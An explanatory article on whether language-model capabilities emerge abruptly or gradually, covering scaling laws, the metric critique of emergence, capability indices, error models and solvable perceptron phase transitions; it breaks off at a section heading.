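# Model capacity and whether AI capabilities arrive abruptly or gradually

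## What it means for a capability to arrive abruptly

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, improve as their developers give them more parameters, more text and more computing power. Their average error in predicting text falls smoothly, along a curve that researchers can fit to small models and extend, with some success, to larger ones. But on a particular task, models below a certain size may score near zero while models a few times larger do well. Since 2022, researchers have called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They disagree about how many of the reported jumps reflect abrupt changes in the models themselves and how many result from the way the tasks were scored.

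### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers but never write facts or grammar into them, as an introduction from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains. They find out what the network can do after it has been trained. The number of parameters largely determines the network's capacity, meaning how much it can store or represent.

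A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. In post-training, they train the model further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as a correct solution. Post-training can bring out abilities that were hard to see after pretraining and can add new ones, so a jump in ability between two released products need not come from pretraining.

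The measure of error in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Since the loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, a researcher who reports log-perplexity is reporting the loss.

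### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the laboratory DeepMind, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

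E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect model couldn't guess every next word of a text, so E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, since even the best possible network of size N does worse than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the added loss from finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and makes a limited number of adjustments. Doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by about 18 percent, whatever the starting number.

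Hoffmann and colleagues used the fit to argue that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they had seen. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives losses of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, or perplexities of about 6.9 and 7.3. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The change varied widely by subject. Scores rose from 56.3 to 70.4 percent in anatomy, stayed at 41.1 in machine learning, and fell from 37.0 to 32.0 in college mathematics. Some of these subjects have only about a hundred questions, so part of the variation is chance, but nobody could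 have predicted the anatomy score from the loss.

A skill can arrive abruptly without a visible drop in the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with any given skill. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by 0.0003. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a simple model in which the total loss is a sum over the skills a network still lacks, each weighted by how often text requires it. If a few skills are common and a great many are rare, and the network learns the most common ones first, the total loss falls smoothly even though each skill arrives all at once.

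The formula has limits even as a forecast of loss. It is still widely used, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power grows between the models used to fit it and the model whose loss it predicts. Also, D is only the number of tokens, so it is the same for a trillion tokens of near-identical web pages as for a trillion tokens of varied text.

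### Three horizontal axes

A change is abrupt relative to something, and debates about emergence run together at least three possible horizontal axes.

One is training time within a single run. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe a well-known case. Small language models learned to continue repeated sequences within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Given "A B C A B", for example, they learned to predict "C". The overall loss curve had only a small bump at that point.

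Another possible horizontal axis is scale, where each point is a finished model and parameters, data or computing power increase to the right. The 2022 definition of emergence refers to this axis. "Scale" is ambiguous, because two models with equal parameter counts can differ a good deal in loss if one was trained on more data. The Chinchilla result implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and developers often train small models far beyond it to make them cheap to run.

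The remaining axis is calendar time, with models in order of release. Almost everything changes between releases, including size, data, post-training and the tools around the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in pace around April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new training method is a plausible cause of such an acceleration, but its effect would not appear on a plot of pretraining loss against parameters.

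An ability can appear suddenly on one axis and gradually on another. Suppose every model acquires some skill in a burst during training, and larger models merely do so earlier. A comparison of finished models will show no jump, because all of them have the skill. Or suppose an ability improves steadily as computing power rises tenfold, and a developer's next release uses ten times as much as its last. Users then see the whole improvement on one day. Plots against scale can also make a rise look steep because their horizontal axis is usually logarithmic. A rise that takes a tenfold increase in computing power fills a single division of the grid, however much money and time that increase required.

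### Discontinuities, phase transitions and crossovers

A discontinuity is a break in a curve, where a quantity takes one value just before a point and a different one just after it. A phase transition is a change of behaviour at a critical value of some quantity, and it becomes sharp only in the limit of infinite system size. For example, a litre of water contains more than 10^25 molecules, so its freezing point looks exact, whereas a cluster of a few dozen molecules freezes over a range of temperatures. A crossover is a fast change that stays continuous however large the system grows.

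Zhao puts the idea in a formula borrowed from statistical physics. Let s be the size of the system and λ the quantity that an experimenter varies, for example the number of different tasks in the training data. Near a critical value λc, the score of a system that undergoes a phase transition is approximately

score ≈ F((λ − λc) · s^(1/ν))

where F is a smooth curve and ν a positive constant. At every finite size the score rises smoothly, but the region in which it rises narrows in proportion to s^(−1/ν). With ν = 2, a system 100 times larger has a transition one tenth as wide. In a crossover the width settles at some value above zero. To tell them apart, one has to repeat the whole experiment at several sizes and see whether the rise keeps getting steeper in the predicted way.

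A handful of models cannot show whether a capability arrives abruptly. If four models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters score 2, 3, 71 and 78 percent, the scores fit both a step at 5 billion and an S-shaped curve that climbs steadily from 3 to 10 billion. With one run per size, luck may also affect the scores, because runs that differ only in their random starting point (the seed) can end with different abilities. Training many models between 3 and 10 billion could show that the climb is smooth, but this would not distinguish a crossover from a phase transition, because both would produce a smooth climb at finite size.

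Plots against parameter count also can't show whether a transition narrows as the system grows, because the size of the system is already the horizontal axis. A physicist can test for narrowing by varying the temperature at one sample size, then repeating the measurement with larger samples. Experimenters can do the same with neural networks by varying the data at a fixed network size, then repeating the experiment with larger networks.

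Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. Barez and colleagues call any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internals a "phase transition", and say explicitly that they do not assume a discontinuity. Zhao considers talk of phase transitions merely qualitative unless the researcher specifies both an infinite-size limit and an order parameter, a quantity that tracks which phase the system is in.

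The choice of measure on the vertical axis can also produce a jump by itself. In an example from Zhao, a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the test records only whether the score has passed a fixed threshold. The plot then jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing in the model changed suddenly. According to Barez and colleagues, a behaviour may also appear suddenly while the internal mechanism for it has been forming gradually, so even a real jump in behaviour is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

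### Capability indices

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure long-term trends. If the benchmark is hard, early models all score zero, and if it is easy, recent models all get full marks. Developers also rarely run all their models on the same set of benchmarks. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model to try to get around these problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does so with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation, which in words is

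expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If one model took tests P and Q and another took Q and R, their results on Q place P and R on the same scale. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The version that Ho and colleagues published used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs. The equation uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit are free choices. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 in November 2026,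 for Claude Fable 5.2.

A benchmark's slope affects how abrupt progress looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 on the ECI scale), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI scale should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The same steady gain in general capability therefore looks gradual on WeirdML and abrupt on ARC-AGI because the tests have different slopes.

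An index also has weaknesses. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do; in their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Their method for detecting accelerations also reported one 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that contained none. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay, makes the more basic objection that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, so a bend in the trend may be an artefact of measurement. IQ has much the same problem, since the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The objection seems sound, but it applies most strongly to claims about changes of pace, because a ranking of models depends much less on the spacing.

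Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own version of Epoch AI's ECI, called the AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds data from internal benchmarks, and Anthropic has published results since the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026. Because the data differ, AECI and ECI values are not interchangeable.

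### Three candidate causes

When a jump is real, the three main candidate causes are parameter count, data diversity and task structure. A small network may lack the capacity to hold a skill alongside everything else that lowers its loss. Data diversity is how many different tasks, rules or kinds of text the training data contains, as distinct from the amount of data. Zhao describes a mathematical result for a simplified language-model architecture in which low diversity leads the network to memorize its training tasks, while high diversity leads it to a method that also works on new ones. Task structure includes how many steps must all be right and whether a partial solution already lowers the error. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 70 percent of the time completes the whole task about 3 percent of the time, but at 95 percent per step it succeeds about 60 percent of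 the time.

People who test models for dangerous abilities need to know whether an abrupt gain comes from parameter count, data diversity or task structure. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale, which would leave defenders less time to prepare than a gradual improvement would. If the cause is parameter count, the risk comes when a developer trains a larger model, and tests on smaller versions may offer little reassurance. If the cause is data diversity, an ability could appear in a model no larger than the last one because the developer changed the training mixture, and a rule that requires new tests only above a certain size would not cover it. If the cause is task structure, testers have the best chance of advance warning, because they can measure the separate steps and watch them improve before the whole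 task succeeds, provided they know what the steps are.

That proviso affects when and how often to test. Barez and colleagues warn that if a small increase in scale or training time can produce a new ability, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Signals from inside the network might give earlier warning, but nearly all the evidence for them so far comes from researchers who already knew which ability had appeared and went back through saved checkpoints to look for its beginnings.

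## Arithmetic and BIG-Bench: the 2022 claim of emergence and the critique of its metrics

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the claim of emergence its standard form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They drew mostly on published results for OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each task's score against training compute, and counted an ability as absent while the score stayed near random guessing and as present once it rose well above that. Most of the tests used few-shot prompts, which give the model a few solved examples before the question but no further training on the task.

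### Where the scores left chance

One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored close to zero, but the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train, scored much higher. LaMDA scores didn't rise until 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations, so the size needed for this jump depended on the model family as well as the task.

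| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | Smallest model well above chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 |
| MMLU (57-subject exam) | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |

Only the arithmetic curve has models of similar size on both sides of the rise. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the MMLU scores can't show whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steadily.

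Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at it even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters. But size wasn't the only factor. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

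Those 14 tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two members of the team sorted 210 of its tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. They were surprised that a relatively low share of the tasks labeled "arithmetic" and "mathematics" were emergent, although arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence.

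Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, could make many small improvements look like one jump. This objection would soon dominate the debate. They also computed LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, and it improved at model sizes where the ordinary score was flat. On the three tasks that were multiple-choice, however, the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together in the smaller models and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. Larger models give extremely low probabilities less often, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the loss on the right answer can fall without the model getting better at picking it out.

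### Exact match as a power of per-token accuracy

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a quantitative argument. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of producing a given token correctly is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens, exact match requires all of them to be right, and the errors are independent, the expected score is

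exact match = p^L

An alternative score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If we ignore insertions and deletions, its expected value is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The two scores compare as follows for a ten-token answer.

| p | Exact match, p^10 | Expected wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
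| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, and exact match rises by 11 points. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the model makes only 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but exact match rises by 49 points.

Exact match rises steeply with p, but how steeply it rises with model size depends on how fast p rises as models grow. Exact match equals e^(−L × loss), so halving the loss raises the score to its square root. Suppose the loss on the answer tokens halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, roughly the rate at which the parameter term of the Chinchilla scaling law shrinks. If a model with 1 billion parameters gets 0.1 percent of ten-token answers right, one with 10 billion gets 3 percent, one with 100 billion 18 percent and one with a trillion 42 percent.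 Going from 10 to 90 percent requires the loss to fall by a factor of 22, which at this rate takes more than four tenfold increases. For twenty-token answers the curve has the same shape, but each score requires a model ten times larger. So exact match can account for a jump between neighbouring model sizes only if the loss on the answer tokens falls much faster than average loss, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why it would.

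Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the researchers scored the outputs by exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. Four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. The effect of answer length is better evidence. As answers grew from one digit to five, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance increased roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

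One reply is that partial credit often rewards useless answers. Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more helpful than −2.591, even though it is closer. Similarly, if someone asks a model for code that breaks into a computer, one wrong instruction usually makes the attack fail. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares the situation to an athlete whose jumps get gradually higher but who either clears a one-metre hurdle or doesn't. Barak accepts that changing the metric removes many abrupt curves. But before anyone has solved a reasoning task, it may be unclear which steps to track separately.

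### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the assumption that token errors are independent is false, but they defend it as an approximation. The approximation can be far off. Suppose answers are ten tokens long and each token is right 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the exact-match score is about 35 percent. If the errors all fall in the same answers, the score is 90 percent, and if every answer contains exactly one error, it is zero.

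In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) examined how errors are distributed in addition. They gave 2025 frontier models pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, 100 problems at each length, and asked for only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9 percent of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of those of GPT-5 and 92.4 percent of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was a wrong carry where a column of digits added up to 9 or 10. These carry mistakes behaved much as the simple formula assumes, but with n as the number of such columns rather than the number of digits. A model that errs on each of these columns with probability q gets all n right with probability (1 − q)^n.

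The other common mistake was misalignment, in which the model shifts one number a few places sideways before adding, which can make the whole answer wrong. On problems of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers therefore fell into two groups, one at a short edit distance from the correct answer and one at a long distance. Edit distance counts one shifted number as dozens of errors, although it is meant to be the fair, linear alternative to exact match.

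For longer repetitive tasks the formula does worse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including arithmetic, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They found that a fixed, independent error rate per token did not fit the data well. In their own model, small inaccuracies in how the network attends to earlier tokens add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. The result is a formula with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a count of the directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions it reduces to

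accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63 percent at length 100 would give 80 percent at length 50 and 40 percent at length 200, a much gentler decline. The formula fitted most of the tasks closely, though it deviated on some and failed completely on one.

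*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found near-perfect accuracy on short sequences and then a drop steeper than independent errors would produce. One possible reason is that models become more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports, though not in reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators. If the number of key tokens grows slowly with length, accuracy would instead fall more slowly than p^L.

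These studies vary the length of a task for a given model, but their results also bear on emergence, which concerns how performance on the same task changes from model to model. If accuracy collapses around some length, and that length increases with each new model, then models will go quickly from failing to passing a test of any fixed length once the collapse point exceeds that length. Correlated errors can therefore make the rise with model size steeper than p^L implies.

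### Small test sets and very large samples

Apart from nonlinear scoring, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the flat part of the curves to test sets too small to detect low accuracy. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When they generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance, even by exact match.

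*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took this much further with a method called PassUntil. It has a model answer the same question repeatedly, checks each answer automatically, and stops after a fixed number of successes r, usually one or two. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The paper capped K at about 100,000, which allowed it to detect success rates near 10^−5. The resolution is "infinite" only in the sense that running more attempts makes smaller rates measurable.

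They trained two series of models from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used all but the largest to predict the largest. If every token's loss falls as the same power of the parameter count N, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

which is the p^L argument again, with the answer's length absorbed into the constant c. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend. To improve the fit, Hu and colleagues drew a separate curve for each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent and measured 5.990 percent.

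That was the best of four predictions. The same method was 3 percent too high on HumanEval for the other series, 2 percent too high on questions about dates, and 19 percent too high on naming a film from a string of emoji, a task Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. These are still good forecasts for success rates as low as a quarter of a percent. But the largest model used for fitting had 1.5 billion parameters, and the model being predicted was only 1.6 times as large. The method also needs tasks on which guessing almost never works. With four answer options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and the resulting noise can hide any small gain.

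Hu and colleagues also studied eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately odd patterns in the examples, such as dates written in an unusual format. On five of them, the success rate grew faster and faster relative to the formula, which they called accelerated emergence. They proved that the number of steps in a task can't explain this. If each step's success rate follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task, and growth slows relative to the formula. They suggested instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, though they described their validation of the idea as superficial. Wei and colleagues had listed this group of tasks as improving smoothly, so a curve that looks smooth in an ordinary plot can still be hard to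 extrapolate.

Even very low success rates can matter. An attacker who can check results automatically and retry cheaply may find a model useful even if it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, since 3,000 independent attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. On an ordinary test set of a few hundred questions, such a model would often score zero.

### Counting metrics and making jumps on purpose

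Most models in the 2022 survey were not open to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench scores. They looked for curves in which the difference between the best and worst score was large compared with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The strength of this evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The team also raised the problem of multiple comparisons. Over 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give tens of thousands of curves, and some will show a jump by chance.

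Multiple-choice grade is a different case from p^L because the answer can be a single token. The model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the right one goes from 0.40 to 0.49 to 0.51 scores 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. The thresholds on individual questions produce a jump in the average score only if many questions cross them at about the same model size.

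The team used image models to show that a metric can create emergence where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. They saw similar results in networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not which of the jumps in language models have that cause.

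Wei and colleagues had tried partial credit before the critique. On three tasks that require written answers, they used every metric BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues responded with simulations in which BLEU and one version of ROUGE were themselves sharp. BLEU, for example, gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four tokens with the reference, unless the scorer applies a correction. This weakens the partial-credit result, but the task of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet is harder to dismiss because, as Wei points out, LaMDA's loss itself had a large kink there.

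Later work has produced more such cases. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length, jumped simultaneously during training. Barez and colleagues conclude from the literature that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during single training runs.

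*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a direct re-test on successive checkpoints of OLMo3, a model family whose data and checkpoints are public. In one test, the prompt contains three solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. The swings persisted when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same training run, which is evidence against general noise as the cause.

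This result disproves the idea that a continuous metric always removes a jump. It is weaker evidence that new abilities arrive at a critical model size, because the horizontal axis is training time and the model could already do the sums. The abrupt change is in which of two conflicting habits the model follows on the test.

### From a smooth curve to a forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after the jumps were known. Wei objects in a post that nobody had yet shown substantial evidence that measuring such a metric on small models could predict a large model's exact-match or multiple-choice scores. In the 2022 survey, loss had improved in models below the threshold, but the curves didn't show where the threshold was. Wei contrasts this with GPT-4, whose loss on some tests could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours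 couldn't be predicted even from models with half its compute.

The post also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. p^L alone can't explain this, because it rises whenever p rises. A falling score means either that p fell or that the pattern of errors changed. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, presents a similar difficulty because it made small models worse and large ones much better.

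*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that would meet the objection. The researcher scores a family of models with both the original metric and a continuous one, fits a curve using only the models below the jump, predicts the model size at which the original score should jump, and checks the prediction against the actual result. Hu and colleagues ran something close to this test over a narrow range of model sizes. Later studies, described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), have used continuous scores to make real forecasts. Zhao recommends further checks before claiming emergence, such as varying the prompts and removing the solved examples, because a jump may reflect a model's ability to use examples rather than the skill under test.

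Public accounts of the critique went further than the critique itself. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) included a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper should not be read as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. They established that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model, and that a score of zero on a small test is not evidence that an ability is absent. They did not show how to predict when a model will complete a whole task reliably.

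## Two solvable networks from statistical physics

In some networks the weights themselves change abruptly as the amount of training data grows, so a jump in performance can't be an artefact of scoring. The clearest examples are simple enough to solve on paper with methods physicists developed for magnets and disordered materials. Two of these networks differ only in the values their weights may take, yet with more data the error falls smoothly in one and drops suddenly to zero in the other.

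### The teacher-student setup

A perceptron is a single-layer neural network. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a teacher-student model, one perceptron, called the teacher, has random weights and labels P random inputs. A training procedure then sets the weights of a second perceptron, the student, using only these P labelled examples.

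Researchers vary P/N, the number of examples per weight, and let P and N grow to infinity together. In that limit, as *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* explains, all training sets give the same error with probability one, so the theory can predict a single curve.

The order parameter is the overlap R between student and teacher. If all weights are +1 or −1, R is the fraction of weights on which the two agree minus the fraction on which they differ. It is 0 for unrelated perceptrons and 1 for identical ones. In general, R is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as arrows in N-dimensional space. The review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* relates it to the student's error rate on new inputs:

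error = arccos(R)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Each perceptron splits the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary. If the student's and teacher's boundaries cross at 60 degrees, R is 0.5 and a random input falls between them one time in three, so the error is 33 percent.

Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung compared the two kinds of weights in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990). With continuous weights, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With discrete weights, it can drop discontinuously to zero. Their methods were not rigorous, but Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues later proved the underlying formulas in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017).

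### Counting the students that fit the data

With weights of plus or minus 1 there are 2^N possible students, and a short calculation shows roughly when the wrong ones run out. A student with overlap R agrees with the teacher on a fraction (1 + R)/2 of the weights. For large N, the number of such students is about

exp(N · H((1 + R)/2)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is the entropy, here the logarithm of the number of students per weight. Each of these students gives the right label for a random example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, so it fits all P examples with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π)^P. Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected number of students that survive the data:

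exp(N · [H((1 + R)/2) + (P/N) · ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)])

The number grows exponentially with N if the bracket is positive and shrinks exponentially towards zero if it is negative. Setting the bracket to zero gives the amount of data that eliminates the students at each overlap.

| Overlap R | Weights that agree | Error on new inputs | Entropy H | P/N that eliminates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
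| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 0.562 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 25% | 0.423 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 14% | 0.199 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 4.5% | 0.031 | 0.68 |

The last imperfect students to disappear are those near R = 0.7, which mislabel a quarter of new inputs. Once P/N exceeds about 1.45, only the teacher is left. Students that are almost right disappear much earlier because there are few of them. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues describe the surviving students as a ring around the teacher, with an empty gap inside it. By this count, at 1.2 examples per weight, any wrong student that fits the data almost certainly has an error between about 12 and 43 percent. More data can't move such a student gradually towards the teacher, because no students in the gap fit the data.

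The count also shows that the transition sharpens as N grows. For students at R = 0.7 with N = 1,000, the expected number of survivors falls from about a million at 1,400 examples to about one four-millionth at 1,500. With N = 100, the same change in P/N reduces it only from about 4 to about 0.2.

For continuous weights one has to compare volumes instead of numbers. Among all possible students, those with error ε take up a volume of roughly sin(πε)^N, and each fits the data with probability (1 − ε)^P. When ε is small, the logarithm of the product, per weight, is approximately

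ln ε − (P/N) · ε + a constant

This is largest at ε = N/P, so doubling the data halves the typical error. A more careful calculation changes the constant but not the form. There is no gap, because a continuous weight can move by an arbitrarily small amount, so there are always students slightly closer to the teacher than the current one. With binary weights, students close to the teacher become scarce too quickly. For R above 0.99, halving the error halves the chance of a mistake on each example but cuts the entropy to less than a third.

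### Why 1.45 is only an upper bound

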